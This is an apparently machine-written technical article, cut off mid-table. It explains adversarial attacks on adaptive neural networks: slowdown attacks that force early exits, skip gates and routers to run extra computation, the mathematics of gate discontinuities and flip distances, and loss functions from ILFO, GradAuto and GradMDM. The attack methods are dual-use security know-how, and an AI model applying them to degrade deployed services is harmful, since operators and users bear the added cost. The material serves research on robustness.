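# Adversarial attacks on layer skipping, early exits and routing in adaptive neural networks

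## How adaptive networks choose what to compute

An adaptive neural network chooses, for each input, which of its parts to run. It may stop partway, skip some layers, or send the input to a few of many sub-networks. A fixed network runs the same operations on every input, so it uses as much computation to classify a clear photograph of a horse as one taken from an odd angle. Engineers build adaptive networks to save time and energy, especially on phones and other small devices. The savings come from decisions based on the input, so anyone who controls the input has some control over those decisions. An adversarial attack makes a small, deliberate change to the input that changes one or more of these decisions, causing the network to do more work, run different layers or give a different answer.

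In symbols, a fixed network with n layers computes

y = Fₙ( … F₂(F₁(x)) … ),

where x is the input, y the output and each F a layer. Han, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Dynamic Neural Networks*, a survey of the field, describe adaptive designs as departures from this chain: the chain may end before layer n, some of its links may drop out, or a layer may split into branches of which only a few run.

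### Early exits and their stopping rules

An early exit is a classifier attached partway through a network, where computation can stop. In *Shallow-Deep Networks*, Kaya, Hong and Dumitras (2018) added six exits to each of four standard image classifiers, after the layers nearest to 15%, 30%, 45%, 60%, 75% and 90% of the full computation. Each exit shrinks the features that reach it and feeds them to one small layer, which returns a probability for every class. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of small images, 95% of test images did not need the network's full depth. The share was 81% with a hundred classes and 69% on Tiny ImageNet, which has two hundred. In up to half of a network's errors, some exit had predicted the correct label before later layers changed it to a wrong one. Forcing an input through the full network can therefore change the predicted label as well as increase the amount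 of computation.

In *Multi-Scale Dense Networks for Resource Efficient Image Classification*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2017) measured two problems with adding early exits to an ordinary network. Early layers capture fine detail but lack the coarse view of the whole image that a classifier needs. Training an early exit also optimises the shared layers for that exit's short-term task, which lowered the final classifier's accuracy by up to 7% in a ResNet (a residual network, in which each block adds a correction to its input). Their design, MSDNet, computes features at several scales in every layer and connects each layer directly to all later ones, so that later layers can recover information an early exit has distorted.

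Every exit needs a stopping rule. Kaya and colleagues let an input exit when confidence, the largest class probability, exceeds a threshold q. If no exit meets the threshold, the network returns its most confident prediction, which may come from an earlier exit even though the input has run through the whole network. MSDNet also stops on the largest probability, with a separate threshold for each exit. However, Hong, Kaya and colleagues (2020) class MSDNet as an entropy-based design and test it as one in *A Panda?*, their study of slowdown attacks on early exits.

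Entropy measures how widely the probabilities spread over the classes:

H = − Σ pⱼ log pⱼ,

where pⱼ is the probability of class j. It is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equal. Teerapittayanon, McDanel and Kung (2017), in *BranchyNet*, let an input leave when its entropy falls below the exit's threshold; the last exit always answers. Their printed formula lacks the minus sign. Taken literally, it would put every input below any positive threshold and send them all out at the first exit. *DistrEE* (2025) gives the rule with the correct sign.

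Confidence and entropy can rank inputs differently. Probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 have the same confidence as 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, but their entropies are 0.69 and 1.04. The difference hardly matters to an attacker because, as Hong and colleagues point out, a uniform distribution has both the highest entropy and the lowest confidence. Pushing an exit's output towards uniform therefore makes the network less likely to stop there under either rule.

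An agreement rule uses only the predicted labels, not their probabilities. *BERT Loses Patience* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2020) puts a classifier after every layer of a language model and stops once the predicted label has stayed the same t times in a row. The main tests set t to 6 in a twelve-layer model, so no input could exit before the seventh layer. On MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, the rule reached 85.1% accuracy, against 81.7% for the entropy rule and 81.5% for the confidence rule. Averaged over eight tasks, it ran 1.57 times as fast as the full model, while the other two ran 1.88 and 1.95 times as fast, but Zhou and colleagues report that it was still more accurate at equal speed. Flattening the probabilities affects this rule only if the top label also changes, and the label has to keep changing because each change just resets the count to zero. *Adaptive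 Deep Neural Network Inference Optimization with EENet* (2023) points out that the rule needs many exits to separate easy inputs from hard ones.

### Skipping layers, channels and tokens

Layer skipping passes over a layer while still running later ones. Residual networks suit it, because a block's output has the same shape as its input and the next block can accept either. In the design of Wang, Yu and colleagues (2017), in *SkipNet*, a gate, which is a small network placed before a block, reads the output of the previous layer and returns 1 or 0:

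xᵢ₊₁ = Gᵢ(xᵢ) · Fᵢ(xᵢ) + (1 − Gᵢ(xᵢ)) · xᵢ.

The block runs if the gate's output G is 1; otherwise its input passes on unchanged. In the first stage of training, the gate computes a number between 0 and 1 and rounds it at 0.5. Rounding has no useful gradient, so backpropagation uses a smooth substitute for it. A second stage uses reinforcement learning, with a reward for every skipped block. The trained networks kept their accuracy within half a percentage point and saved 30% of the computation on ImageNet, a benchmark with a thousand classes, and 86% on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. Each gate's input depends on the decisions of earlier gates, so flipping a decision near the start of the network changes the input to every later gate.

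Other designs skip computation within a layer. A convolutional layer applies many filters in parallel, each producing a feature map called a channel, and *Batch-Shaping for Learning Conditional Channel Gated Networks* (2019) places a separate 0/1 gate on each filter. *Channel Gating Neural Networks* (Hua, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) gates individual output values. Its layer first adds up the contributions of a fraction of its input channels and compares this partial sum with a learned threshold. It adds the remaining channels only where the partial sum reaches the threshold; elsewhere it uses the partial sum in place of the full one. This works to the extent that the partial sum predicts the full sum. In an 18-layer residual network, the average correlation between the two was 0.56 with an eighth of the channels and 0.86 with half of them.

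Gates also use computation. The feed-forward gates in SkipNet used 12.5% or 19% as much computation as the block they controlled, while a recurrent gate shared by all blocks used 0.04% and was more accurate. *Dual Dynamic Inference* (2019) combines layer gates with channel gates, which use more computation, and does not run a channel gate when the layer gate has skipped the layer.

A vision transformer divides an image into patches and represents each patch as a vector, called a token, which passes through a stack of blocks. It can also save computation by reducing the number of tokens between blocks. *A Survey on Dynamic Neural Networks* (Montello, Güldenring and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to do this, dropping some tokens or merging the less significant ones. Every layer still runs, but on fewer tokens, so an attacker who wants to increase the network's computation has to prevent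 tokens from being dropped or merged.

### Routing to experts

A mixture of experts is a layer made of many sub-networks, the experts, with a router that scores them for each input or token. Han and colleagues write its output as

y = α₁F₁(x) + α₂F₂(x) + … + α_N F_N(x),

where F₁ to F_N are the N experts and the router supplies the weights α. If every weight is above zero, every expert has to run and the layer saves nothing. Savings come from hard routing, where most weights are exactly zero and the experts that carry them do not run. Top-k routing keeps the k highest-scoring experts and sets the other weights to zero. With eight experts and k equal to 2, each token takes one of 28 possible pairs.

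### The common form

Most of these mechanisms reduce to one comparison, which Pan, Foo and colleagues (2023), in *GradMDM*, a paper on attacks that raise computation, state for layer and channel gates alike:

g = 1 if G(x) ≥ τ, and g = 0 if G(x) < τ.

G(x) is the gate score, a continuous number, and τ is the threshold. The network runs the unit when g is 1 and skips it when g is 0. A flip is a change in g caused by a change in the input. An input's computational path is the full list of gate decisions. A SkipNet with 32 gates, such as the one Pan and colleagues discuss, has 2³² conceivable paths, more than four billion.

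An early exit fits the formula if the optional unit is everything after the exit. The score is then the entropy, or one minus the confidence, and a high score means computation continues. Exit rules based on agreement fit less well because they count matching labels in whole steps, although the labels still come from continuous scores. In a router, the threshold varies because an expert runs when its score is at least the k-th highest for that token. An expert can therefore be dropped when another expert's score rises, even if its own score stays the same.

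### Perturbing the input

An adversarial perturbation is a vector v that the attacker adds to the input x. The attacker limits its size to a perturbation budget, epsilon (ε), so that the change is hard to see. Usually, this means that no pixel may change by more than ε. Hong and colleagues set ε to 0.03, which on a brightness scale from 0 to 1 is just under 8 of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. They also test limits on the sum of all pixel changes and on their Euclidean length, but a budget under one measure can't be converted into a budget under another.

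Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard method for finding v. The attacker picks a loss J, a number that grows as the attack comes closer to its goal. Each round runs the network on x + v, computes how J responds to each pixel, moves every pixel a small step α in the direction that raises J, and then clips any pixel that has left the budget:

v ← Π( v + α · sign(∇ᵥJ(x + v)) ).

Π stands for the clipping, or projection. To cause a wrong answer, J can be the error on the true label. A slowdown attack perturbs the input to raise the computation, time or energy a network uses, so its J has to depend on the gates or exits. Hong and colleagues sum a loss over all the early exits, which measures how far each exit's output is from a chosen target distribution. They print the update with a plus sign, as above, but it has to be a minus because moving closer to the target means lowering the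 loss.

Some attacks have no fixed budget. Pan and colleagues minimise a weighted sum of two terms, the squared size of the perturbation and a penalty for each gate whose score is still below τ, so the size of the perturbation differs from one input to the next. A comparison between such an attack and a PGD attack is fair only if it reports the perturbation sizes.

Computing the gradient in PGD requires the network's weights. An attack is white-box if the attacker has access to the weights and black-box otherwise. A black-box attacker can query the victim network and learn from its responses, or can craft the perturbation on a surrogate, a different model to which the attacker has full access, and apply it to the victim. The second approach, called a transfer attack, succeeds only if the two models react to the perturbation in similar ways. White-box results show the most an attacker could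 do, so they are better evidence of how fragile a network is than of the risk to a deployed service whose weights are secret.

Attackers may flip a gate's decision for three reasons. Some want to increase computation, whatever the answer. Some want to change the answer, which is the classic aim against fixed networks, and the gates give them an additional way to do it. Others want to change the path while keeping the answer. A slowdown of this kind is hard to notice because monitoring accuracy does not reveal it. These aims overlap in practice. The slowdown attack of Hong and colleagues usually reduced accuracy even though it was not designed to, and they built separate variants that preserve accuracy or reduce it on purpose.

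### The ceiling on added cost

Take a network with exits at 25%, 60% and 100% of its full cost, and suppose that 50%, 30% and 20% of inputs leave at each. The average cost is

0.5 × 25% + 0.3 × 60% + 0.2 × 100% = 50.5%.

An attacker who forces every input through the whole network raises average computation to 100% of the full amount, which is 1.98 times the average without an attack. No perturbation can raise it further, because the network has nothing left to run. In general, if an adaptive network saves an average share s of its full computation, the worst attack multiplies its average computation by 1/(1 − s).

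The table applies this to published savings. Wang and colleagues measured the SkipNet figures. Kaya and colleagues' figures for Shallow-Deep Networks are for the case where each input leaves at the first exit that gives the correct label, which no real stopping rule can guarantee.

| Network and data | Computation saved | Largest possible multiplication of average cost |
|---|---|---|
| SkipNet, SVHN | 86% | 7.1 |
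| SkipNet, CIFAR-10 | 50% | 2.0 |
| SkipNet, CIFAR-100 | 37% | 1.6 |
| SkipNet, ImageNet | 30% | 1.4 |
| Shallow-Deep Networks, CIFAR-10 | 73% | 3.7 |
| Shallow-Deep Networks, CIFAR-100 | 55% | 2.2 |
| Shallow-Deep Networks, Tiny ImageNet | 40% | 1.7 |

The more computation an adaptive network saves, the more an attack can add back. A cautious threshold lets fewer inputs exit early, which reduces both the savings and the maximum average increase an attack can cause. The possible increase also varies widely between inputs. In the worked example, an attack can quadruple the computation for an input that would have left at the first exit, but it cannot add any for the fifth of inputs that already run through the whole network. In the BranchyNet version of a 110-layer ResNet, 44.7% of the test images already ran to the end. An attacker free to choose which inputs to send would pick those that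 normally exit early, and could then increase computation by more than the maximum average for all inputs.

Gates and exits add their own overhead, so a fully slowed adaptive network can use more computation than the fixed network it replaced. With SkipNet's most computationally demanding gate, the increase is about 19% per block. Operators who plan capacity around average computation face another risk. Huang and colleagues choose MSDNet's thresholds on a validation set to keep a batch's expected computation within a given computational budget, but that expectation holds only while incoming images resemble the validation images.

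Channel gating and token pruning likewise reach their maximum computation when they keep every channel or token. Top-k routing differs because the router always picks k experts. If the experts are the same size, each of the 28 pairs in the earlier example needs the same number of operations. Changing the router's choice then changes the path, and perhaps the answer, but not the operation count.

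## Why hard decisions make a network unstable: the mathematical results

A function is continuous if a small enough change in its input keeps the change in its output as small as desired. Ordinary fixed networks are continuous, and hard gates make them discontinuous. Both facts can be proved in a few lines. How much the discontinuity helps an attacker is harder to determine, because it depends on how close real inputs lie to the points where the gates' decisions change, and on how much the network's results differ between the two sides.

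### Where the pieces of a network meet

Many image classifiers use rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU returns its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. The two formulas agree at zero, so the function is continuous there even though its slope changes abruptly. The other operations in such a network, mostly multiplying by weights, adding and taking maxima, are also continuous, and so is any chain of these operations.

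*Sparsity is Combinatorial Depth* (Su, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes these networks as continuous piecewise-linear functions. Such a network divides the input space into a finite number of flat-sided cells and applies one linear formula inside each. Even a toy network with two inputs and two layers of three units can have 49 cells. An attacker who pushes an input from one cell into the next gains nothing from the crossing itself, because the two formulas give the same output along the shared border.

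The Lipschitz constant L of a network F measures its sensitivity. It is the smallest number for which

‖F(x + v) − F(x)‖ ≤ L · ‖v‖

holds for every input x and every perturbation v. A ReLU network has a finite L. It may be very large, which is why small perturbations can change the answers of fixed networks too, but an attacker who halves the perturbation also halves the limit on its effect.

A hard gate has no such limit. Tao, Duan and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-aware Adversarial Attack of Adaptive Neural Networks*, write a gated unit as

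f′ = o(x) · Φ(f),

where f is the feature the unit reads, Φ is its computation and o(x) is either 0 or 1. Suppose two inputs approach the gate's threshold from opposite sides. The distance between them shrinks to zero, while the difference between their outputs stays close to Φ(f). The ratio of the two grows without bound, so no finite L exists unless Φ(f) happens to be zero at the threshold. The same jump makes an attacker's gradients less reliable, since a gradient describes only the side on which the input currently lies.

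### The size of the jump

Write R(x) for the correction that a residual block adds to its input. With g for the gate's decision, SkipNet's gating formula becomes

xᵢ₊₁ = xᵢ + g · R(xᵢ).

A flip therefore changes the result by exactly R(xᵢ), a jump of size ‖R(xᵢ)‖, where R(xᵢ) is the block's output before the network adds it to the input. For example, if the input is a single number, the block adds 2, and the gate runs the block when the input is at least 1, then 0.999 stays 0.999 but 1.001 becomes 3.001. A ReLU that bends at 1 would turn the same inputs into 0 and 0.001.

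Other designs also have jumps. In channel gating, which uses a partial sum in place of the full sum, the jump is the contribution of the skipped channels. For an early exit, it is the difference between that exit's output and the output the network would return if it continued.

How much the jump changes the final output depends on the layers that follow. If they contain no gates and have a Lipschitz constant L, the jump changes the final output by at most L · ‖R(xᵢ)‖, and possibly not at all. If they contain gates, the jump may push one of them over its threshold and cause a second jump.

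The amount of computation is also a discontinuous function of the input. The size of its jumps does not depend on R, because running a block takes the same number of operations whether the block changes the features a lot or not at all.

### The distance to a flip

A large jump is of no use to an attacker who cannot reach it. For a linear gate the distance has an exact formula. Let the gate score be

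G(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b,

with one weight for each of the d pixel values, and let the margin m be the distance between this score and the threshold, m = |G(x) − τ|. The attacker may move each pixel value by at most ε. A change of vⱼ in pixel j moves the score by wⱼvⱼ, so the best choice is to move every pixel by the full ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight. All the contributions then point the same way and add up to

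ε · (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_d|) = ε · ‖w‖₁.

The sum in brackets is the L1 norm of the weights. The attacker reaches the threshold as soon as this shift equals the margin, so the smallest sufficient budget is

ε* = m / ‖w‖₁.

With a margin of 0.05 and a norm of 10, ε* is 0.005, a sixth of the common budget of 0.03 and little more than one of the 255 brightness steps in an image file. A budget of 0.03 can move this gate's score by up to 0.3, enough to change its decision on any input with a margin below 0.3. Pixels that are already fully black or white can move in only one direction, which increases the required distance somewhat.

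Random noise shifts the score much less than an adversarial change of the same size. If each pixel moves up or down by ε at random, the contributions mostly cancel, and the typical shift in the score is ε times the Euclidean length of w. A small colour image from CIFAR-10 has 3,072 pixel values. If all the weights have the same size and the L1 norm is still 10, the Euclidean length is 10/√3072, or 0.18. Random noise at the full budget of 0.03 then shifts the score by about 0.005, a ninth of the margin, and will almost never flip the gate. An adversary can flip it with a sixth of that budget. The contrast is weaker when a few pixels carry most of the weight.

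Real gates usually sit deep in the network and read features instead of pixels, so their scores are not linear in the image. Replacing w with the gradient of the score turns the formula into an estimate of the distance to a flip. Dividing the margin by a valid Lipschitz constant for the score, measured against the largest pixel change, gives a lower bound on that distance. An attacker whose budget is below this bound cannot flip the gate, although the true distance may be much longer.

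A router compares experts' scores with one another, so its margin is the gap between the lowest score it selects and the highest it rejects. Labzin, Dzhalilov and colleagues (2026) prove in *Evidence for Shared Routing Geometry and Dynamics in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* that the selected set cannot change if every score moves by less than half this gap. For example, if a router selects two experts from scores of 2.0, 1.5, 1.4 and 0.3, the gap is 0.1. If every score moves by less than 0.05, the second expert stays above 1.45 and the third stays below it. Labzin and colleagues needed the result to judge errors in predicted routing states, but it holds for any error, including one chosen by an attacker.

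Their condition is sufficient without being necessary. A perturbation that raises all four scores by 1 changes nothing, because only differences between scores count. For a linear router, replacing a selected expert i with a rejected expert j takes a budget of

(zᵢ − zⱼ) / ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖₁,

where z stands for the scores and w for the experts' weight vectors. The flip distance is the smallest such value over all pairs of a selected and a rejected expert. The nearest rival need not be the runner-up: if two experts have almost parallel weights, their scores rise and fall together, and even a small gap between them is hard to close.

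Designers can also limit how fast a router's scores change as its input changes. *L2R* (Yang, Togo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a router that explicitly controls the Lipschitz behaviour of its scores, and reports more stable routing geometry. Less sensitive scores help only if the margins don't shrink by the same factor. Dividing all of a router's weights by ten makes its scores ten times less sensitive but also makes its margins ten times smaller, so an input must still move just as far to flip a routing decision.

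### How many paths there are

Routers multiply the number of possible paths faster than skip gates do. A SkipNet with 32 gates allows about 4.3 billion paths. OLMoE, one of the models Labzin and colleagues studied, selects 8 of 64 experts for every token, which allows about 4.4 billion different sets in a single layer, and it has sixteen such layers. Su and colleagues prove that the largest possible number of linear cells in a mixture layer grows in proportion to the number of possible expert sets. They consider this an advantage, since more cells let the network represent more complicated functions.

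The total number of paths is a poor measure of the danger to one input. With a given budget, an attacker can flip only gates whose flip distance is short enough. If five of the 32 gates are within reach and the others stay fixed, the attacker can reach at most 2⁵ = 32 paths. But the gates depend on each other, so some of these combinations may never occur, and flipping an early gate may bring a later one within reach. Counting the reachable paths therefore requires tracing the effects of each flip through the network.

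Adaptive networks differ from fixed ones in that their formulas may disagree at the borders between cells. Fixed ReLU networks also have vast numbers of cells, but their formulas agree at the borders.

### Smooth mixtures and disagreement between experts

A hard router has no Lipschitz constant to calculate, so Puigcerver, Jenatton and colleagues (2022), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Mixture of Experts*, analysed a smooth mixture f, a weighted sum in which every expert runs. The weight pᵢ(x) of each expert fᵢ comes from a softmax, which turns the linear scores ⟨sᵢ, x⟩ into positive numbers that add up to 1. Changing the input alters the mixture's output in two ways: it changes what each expert returns, and it changes how much each expert counts. The product rule of calculus separates the two effects, and the resulting bound on the local slope has a term for each:

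‖∇f(x)‖ ≤ Σ pᵢ(x)Lᵢ + ‖ Σ pᵢ(x) fᵢ(x) (sᵢ − s̄(x)) ‖.

Lᵢ is the Lipschitz constant of expert i, and s̄(x) is the average of the score vectors under the current weights. The first sum is the expert term and the second is the router term. The bound limits the slope in every direction, including the worst one an adversary could choose.

With two experts the router term simplifies to

p₁p₂ · |f₁(x) − f₂(x)| · ‖s₁ − s₂‖.

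The product p₁p₂ is highest, at ¼, when the router weights both experts equally. If one expert has 99% of the weight, the product is 0.0099, about 25 times smaller. The router's term in the bound is large only where the weights are close to even and the experts' outputs differ a lot. For example, if the weights are equal and ‖s₁ − s₂‖ is 8, the router adds 1 to the bound when the outputs differ by 0.5 and 0.02 when they differ by 0.01.

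The formula also shows how a smooth router turns into a hard one. Multiplying both score vectors by 10 makes the router term ten times larger at the even split and the zone where the weights change ten times narrower, but the output still changes by about f₁ − f₂ across that zone. A hard router is the limit of this process, where the zone has no width and the output jumps by the whole difference. The bound is infinite there, so it does not carry over to the sparse models that companies deploy, although the disagreement between experts still determines the size of the jump. *From Local Prediction Error to Final Outputs* (Wang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reaches the same division in a more general setting, where soft routing adds sensitivity in proportion to how much the gate moves and how far apart the experts are, while hard routing requires conditions on the margin.

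Puigcerver and colleagues found a more favourable result for the expert term. They compared one linear model, fitted to all the data, with E linear experts that each fit one part. If the parts lie in mutually perpendicular subspaces, the single model's weight vector is the sum of the experts' perpendicular weight vectors, and its squared length is the sum of their squared lengths. If the experts' vectors are equally long, each expert's Lipschitz constant is smaller than the single model's by a factor of √E, which is 2 for four experts and about 5.7 for 32.

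The advantage depends on the data. Puigcerver and colleagues give a counterexample in which the second half of the inputs is the first half with all signs reversed and the same target values. The single model then has weights of zero and a Lipschitz constant of zero, lower than any expert's. It is stable because it predicts zero for every input, so a low Lipschitz constant is of little use without accuracy. The √E result also assumes that the assignment of inputs to experts is fixed in advance. It shows that specialised experts can be less sensitive than one general model when the routing can't change, but an attack on the router tries to change it.

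### Ties in a top-k router

*Geometric and Stochastic Analysis of Discontinuities in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (Tran Huu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) analyzes hard top-k routing. The output can jump only where a selected and a rejected expert have equal scores. Tran Huu, Nguyen and colleagues classify these points by how many experts tie at the threshold, with n + 1 tied experts giving a discontinuity of order n. If the router selects two experts, for example, scores of 3, 1, 1 and 0 give order 1, and scores of 3, 1, 1 and 1 give order 2.

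At an order-1 tie, one expert replaces one other. Because their scores are equal, they receive the same weight α, and the experts that stay keep theirs. The jump is therefore

α · ‖fᵢ(x) − fⱼ(x)‖,

the counterpart of the router term in the smooth mixture. The tied expert has the lowest weight among the k selected, so α is at most 1/k. A router that selects one expert exposes the full difference between the two, and one that selects two exposes at most half of it.

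Each extra tied expert imposes another equation on the input. In a D-dimensional space, order-1 discontinuities therefore consist of pieces with D − 1 dimensions, order-2 discontinuities of pieces with D − 2, and so on. These pieces have zero volume, so an input drawn at random from a continuous distribution has zero probability of landing exactly on one. But an attacker only needs an input near one, so Tran Huu and colleagues measured the volume of all points within a distance ε of each kind. Inside a ball of radius R, the share of the volume near order-n discontinuities scales as (ε/R)ⁿ. As R grows, the volume near order-1 discontinuities dominates, and the volume near order-2 discontinuities shrinks relative to it in proportion to ε/R.

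The scaling ranks the kinds of boundary, but it does not show that inputs near a boundary are rare, because it leaves out constants that grow with the number of experts and dimensions. For a router with 64 experts and 2,048-dimensional tokens, the leading part of the upper bound for order 1 is about 73,000 · ε/R. Unless ε is below R/73,000, this exceeds the volume of the whole ball and gives no information. Real tokens are also not spread evenly through a ball, so volume is a poor guide to how many are at risk.

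The second half of the analysis models random drift in the input as Brownian motion, the standard model of a particle under many small random pushes. Tran Huu and colleagues prove that the input leaves its region in finite time with probability 1, and that it does so through an order-1 discontinuity. It does not hit a higher-order discontinuity because that would require two or more independent random coordinates to reach exact values at the same moment, which has probability zero in Brownian motion.

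They also bound the time to the first flip:

P(flip by time t) ≥ 2 · (1 − Φ(r / √t)).

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and r is the distance to the nearest boundary, adjusted for how strongly the noise acts in that direction. If the noise is equal in all directions, r is the Euclidean version of the flip distance, so the same distance is relevant to both the adversary and the drift. At t = r², the bound gives a flip probability of at least 32%. By then, in 2,048 dimensions, the drift has typically moved the input about 45 times as far as r, whereas an attacker who knows the weights can reach the boundary by moving the input a distance r in a straight line.

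Given unlimited time, drift also wanders arbitrarily far, so the certainty of an eventual flip does not imply a flip within a perturbation budget of ε = 0.03. An adversary can aim at a higher-order tie or cross several order-1 boundaries in turn, and the theorem rules out neither. Tran Huu and colleagues introduce the random process as one way to picture an adversary who makes small random updates, but they list adversarial and structured perturbations as a limitation of their analysis.

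They confirmed that the jump exists in a trained network, a four-layer mixture of experts for CIFAR-10 that uses four of 32 experts for each input. When they moved an input across a boundary in the third layer, the difference in output stayed above zero however small the step. They chose this input because it had a large gap at its nearest boundary, so the measurement shows that large jumps occur, but not how often.

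### Noise when the routing is right, and when it is wrong

Sun, Nittala and Burkholz (2026), in *Robustness of Mixtures of Experts to Feature Noise*, found conditions under which expert routing makes a model more stable. In their setup, the features are divided into blocks, and each input carries a signal in only one block, while every feature carries random Gaussian noise. A dense linear model uses all the features, including the noise from blocks without a signal, whereas each expert uses only its own block. Both designs have the same total number of parameters, so size does not explain the difference in stability.

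Their first theorem concerns the router. In this block model, a standard statistical classifier comes as close as desired to the best possible routing, with a number of training samples that grows only polynomially with the number of features. Later theorems give the prediction errors. In the simplest case there are k equally likely blocks of one feature each, with signal variance s², noise variance σ² and a true weight of 1. The formulas then reduce to

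experts: σ²s² / (s² + σ²)
dense model: σ²s² / (s²/k + σ²).

The experts' error is smaller whenever k is above 1. The table shows an example with four blocks, a signal variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.1 in training. A model that always output zero would have an error of 1.

| Test condition | Error of the dense model | Error of the experts |
|---|---|---|
| Same noise as in training, correct routing | 0.29 | 0.09 |
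| Noise variance raised to 0.5, correct routing | 1.10 | 0.42 |
| A signal twice as strong added in another block, wrong routing | 2.33 | 4.39 |

According to Sun and colleagues, when routing is correct, the experts still outperform the dense model under stronger noise if the signal variance exceeds four times the training noise. This condition is not always sufficient. With 100 equally likely blocks, a signal variance of 5 and a training noise of 1, their formulas show the dense model doing better once the noise variance at test time passes about 9.4. By that point, both models do worse than one that always outputs zero.

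The last row of the table comes from their misrouting theorem, in which the perturbation carries a signal that belongs to another expert and the router selects that expert. The selected expert's output depends only on this signal, not the original one, while the dense model still uses both. Sun and colleagues conclude only that the dense model may do better in certain situations, for example when only two experts are in use.

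The correct-routing theorems describe random noise. The misrouting theorem describes one particular structured perturbation, which is not optimised against the model and must add a signal stronger than the original. It must be this large because the block model places inputs for different experts in perpendicular directions, which keeps most of them well away from the routing boundary. The theorem shows how much harm a wrong expert can do, but not whether an invisible change to an image could cause misrouting.

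Sun and colleagues also tested trained vision models on ImageNet pictures with added Gaussian noise. An expert model and a dense model had almost the same accuracy on clean images, 84.8% and 84.3%. At the strongest noise level, the expert model scored 59.7% and the dense one 46.6%. The expert model took images at 384 pixels and the dense one at 224, so routing may not explain the whole difference. This noise was also random, so the result is little evidence of how the expert model would handle noise designed to attack its router.

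### When a discontinuity does little harm

A continuous network can be as fragile in practice as a discontinuous one, because an attacker works with finite steps and an image file cannot store a pixel change smaller than 1/255. A continuous network whose output rises by 2 over a brightness change of 0.001 is about as easy to attack as one whose output jumps by 2. Discontinuity removes a guarantee that fixed networks have in principle, but the Lipschitz constants of fixed networks are often too large for the guarantee to help.

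The inference also fails if inputs lie far from the boundaries. With a budget of 0.03, an attacker can move the score of a linear gate with an L1 norm of 10 by 0.3. If the threshold is 0.5 and the scores of real inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the attacker can push 60% of them across it. If all the scores lie below 0.1 or above 0.9, the attacker can push none across, although the gate is just as discontinuous. *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Mixture-of-Experts* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) states the same requirement for small changes to a router's parameters: inputs must rarely fall near routing boundaries for the set of active experts to rarely change. Accuracy on clean data does not show whether a network meets this requirement. An evaluator has to measure the margins and compare them with the attacker's budget, because a margin that withstands random noise may not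 withstand an adversary.

A third exception arises when the network's output is nearly the same on both sides of a boundary. This happens if a block's correction is close to zero where its gate switches, or if two experts return similar outputs where their scores tie. Puigcerver and colleagues suspect that this occurs in practice, because attacks on their vision model changed many routing choices without making it less robust than a dense model. Training does not guarantee it, and an attacker can search for the boundaries where the outputs differ most.

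When an early exit and the final classifier predict the same label, an attacker who prevents the exit does not change the label but still forces the network to run all its remaining layers. The only protection against this kind of slowdown attack is the input's distance from the point where the exit decision flips.

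## Experiments that force skipped layers to run

In trained networks, many gates lie so close to their thresholds that an almost invisible change to an image can flip them. In *ILFO*, Haque, Chauhan and colleagues (2020) presented what they believe was the first attack on an adaptive network's energy consumption, which makes the network run layers it would otherwise skip. Later attacks used more effective searches for the perturbation and extended the method to channel gates and to vision transformers that drop tokens. The main tests of these attacks are all white-box.

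### The first attack

The number of operations a network runs changes only in jumps, so it has no useful gradient. ILFO (Intermediate Output-Based Loss Function Optimization) uses the network's intermediate outputs as a stand-in for its energy consumption. Its loss also penalizes the size of the perturbation. According to the survey *Energy-Latency Attacks* (2025), a preprocessing function keeps pixel values in the valid range without the drawbacks of clipping.

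ILFO's published results cover two networks, SkipNet and SACT. SACT is a residual network that adds up a halting score within each group of blocks and skips the rest of the group once the total is high enough. Haque and colleagues report that ILFO restored up to 100% of the computation these networks save. The averages given in *GradAuto* (Pan, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) are lower, at 81% for SkipNet and 91% for SACT on ImageNet, and 84% and 72% respectively on CIFAR-10.

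These percentages are shares of the saving, not increases in cost. If a network saves a share s of its full computation and an attack restores a share r of that saving, average computation rises by

r · s / (1 − s).

The SkipNet in these tests saves only 15% on ImageNet, so restoring 81% of the saving adds about 14% to the computation.

### A loss built from gate scores

GradAuto and its successor GradMDM (2023), which come largely from the same research group, start from a similar loss. Pan and colleagues write the GradMDM version as

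L = γ · ‖x′ − x‖² − Σ min(Gᵢ, τ),

where x is the original image, x′ the perturbed one, Gᵢ the score of gate i and τ the threshold, which is 0.5 in all the networks they attacked. The weight γ sets how heavily the distortion in the first term counts. The second term falls when the score of a closed gate rises. Once a gate's score passes 0.5, its contribution stays fixed at 0.5, and raising it further gains nothing. ILFO uses a similar loss but sets a different threshold for each gate.

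GradAuto penalizes each gate by max(τ − Gᵢ, 0). This equals τ − min(Gᵢ, τ), so the two attacks' penalties differ only by a constant and have the same gradient. Both attacks also weight each gate by the amount of computation it controls, so one gate counts as much as two gates that each control half as much computation.

To keep pixel values between 0 and 1, both attacks compute the perturbed image as

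x′ = ½ · (tanh(x + δ) + 1),

where δ is the quantity the attack adjusts and tanh is a function that squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. Taken literally, the formula turns a black pixel mid-grey when δ is zero. An implementation therefore has to convert the original image to the tanh scale first, or δ has to undo the change.

### Effort spent on gates that stay closed

A small perturbation can raise the gate scores by only a limited total amount. The baseline loss gives equal weight to an increase in any closed gate's score, however far that gate is from opening. Suppose two closed gates of equal size have scores of 0.35 and 0.20, and the perturbation can raise the scores by 0.20 in total. Raising each score by 0.10 brings them to 0.45 and 0.30. Both gates stay closed, so the attack distorts the image without adding any computation.

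GradMDM's power loss replaces the second term with

− Σ min(Gᵢ, τ)^α,

where α is at least 1. The gradient for a closed gate is now proportional to Gᵢ^(α−1), so gates with higher scores get a stronger push. With α = 3, the weights are the squared scores, 0.1225 and 0.04. The first gate receives 75% of the available rise and reaches 0.501, just enough to open.

The table repeats the example for other values of α, using the weights at the starting scores. The last column shows how much of the saved computation GradMDM restored with each value on ImageNet, in a SkipNet trained with reinforcement learning.

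| α | Weight of a closed gate | Scores after the push | Saving restored in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | equal | 0.450 and 0.300 | 50.7% |
| 2 | its score | 0.477 and 0.273 | 53.0% |
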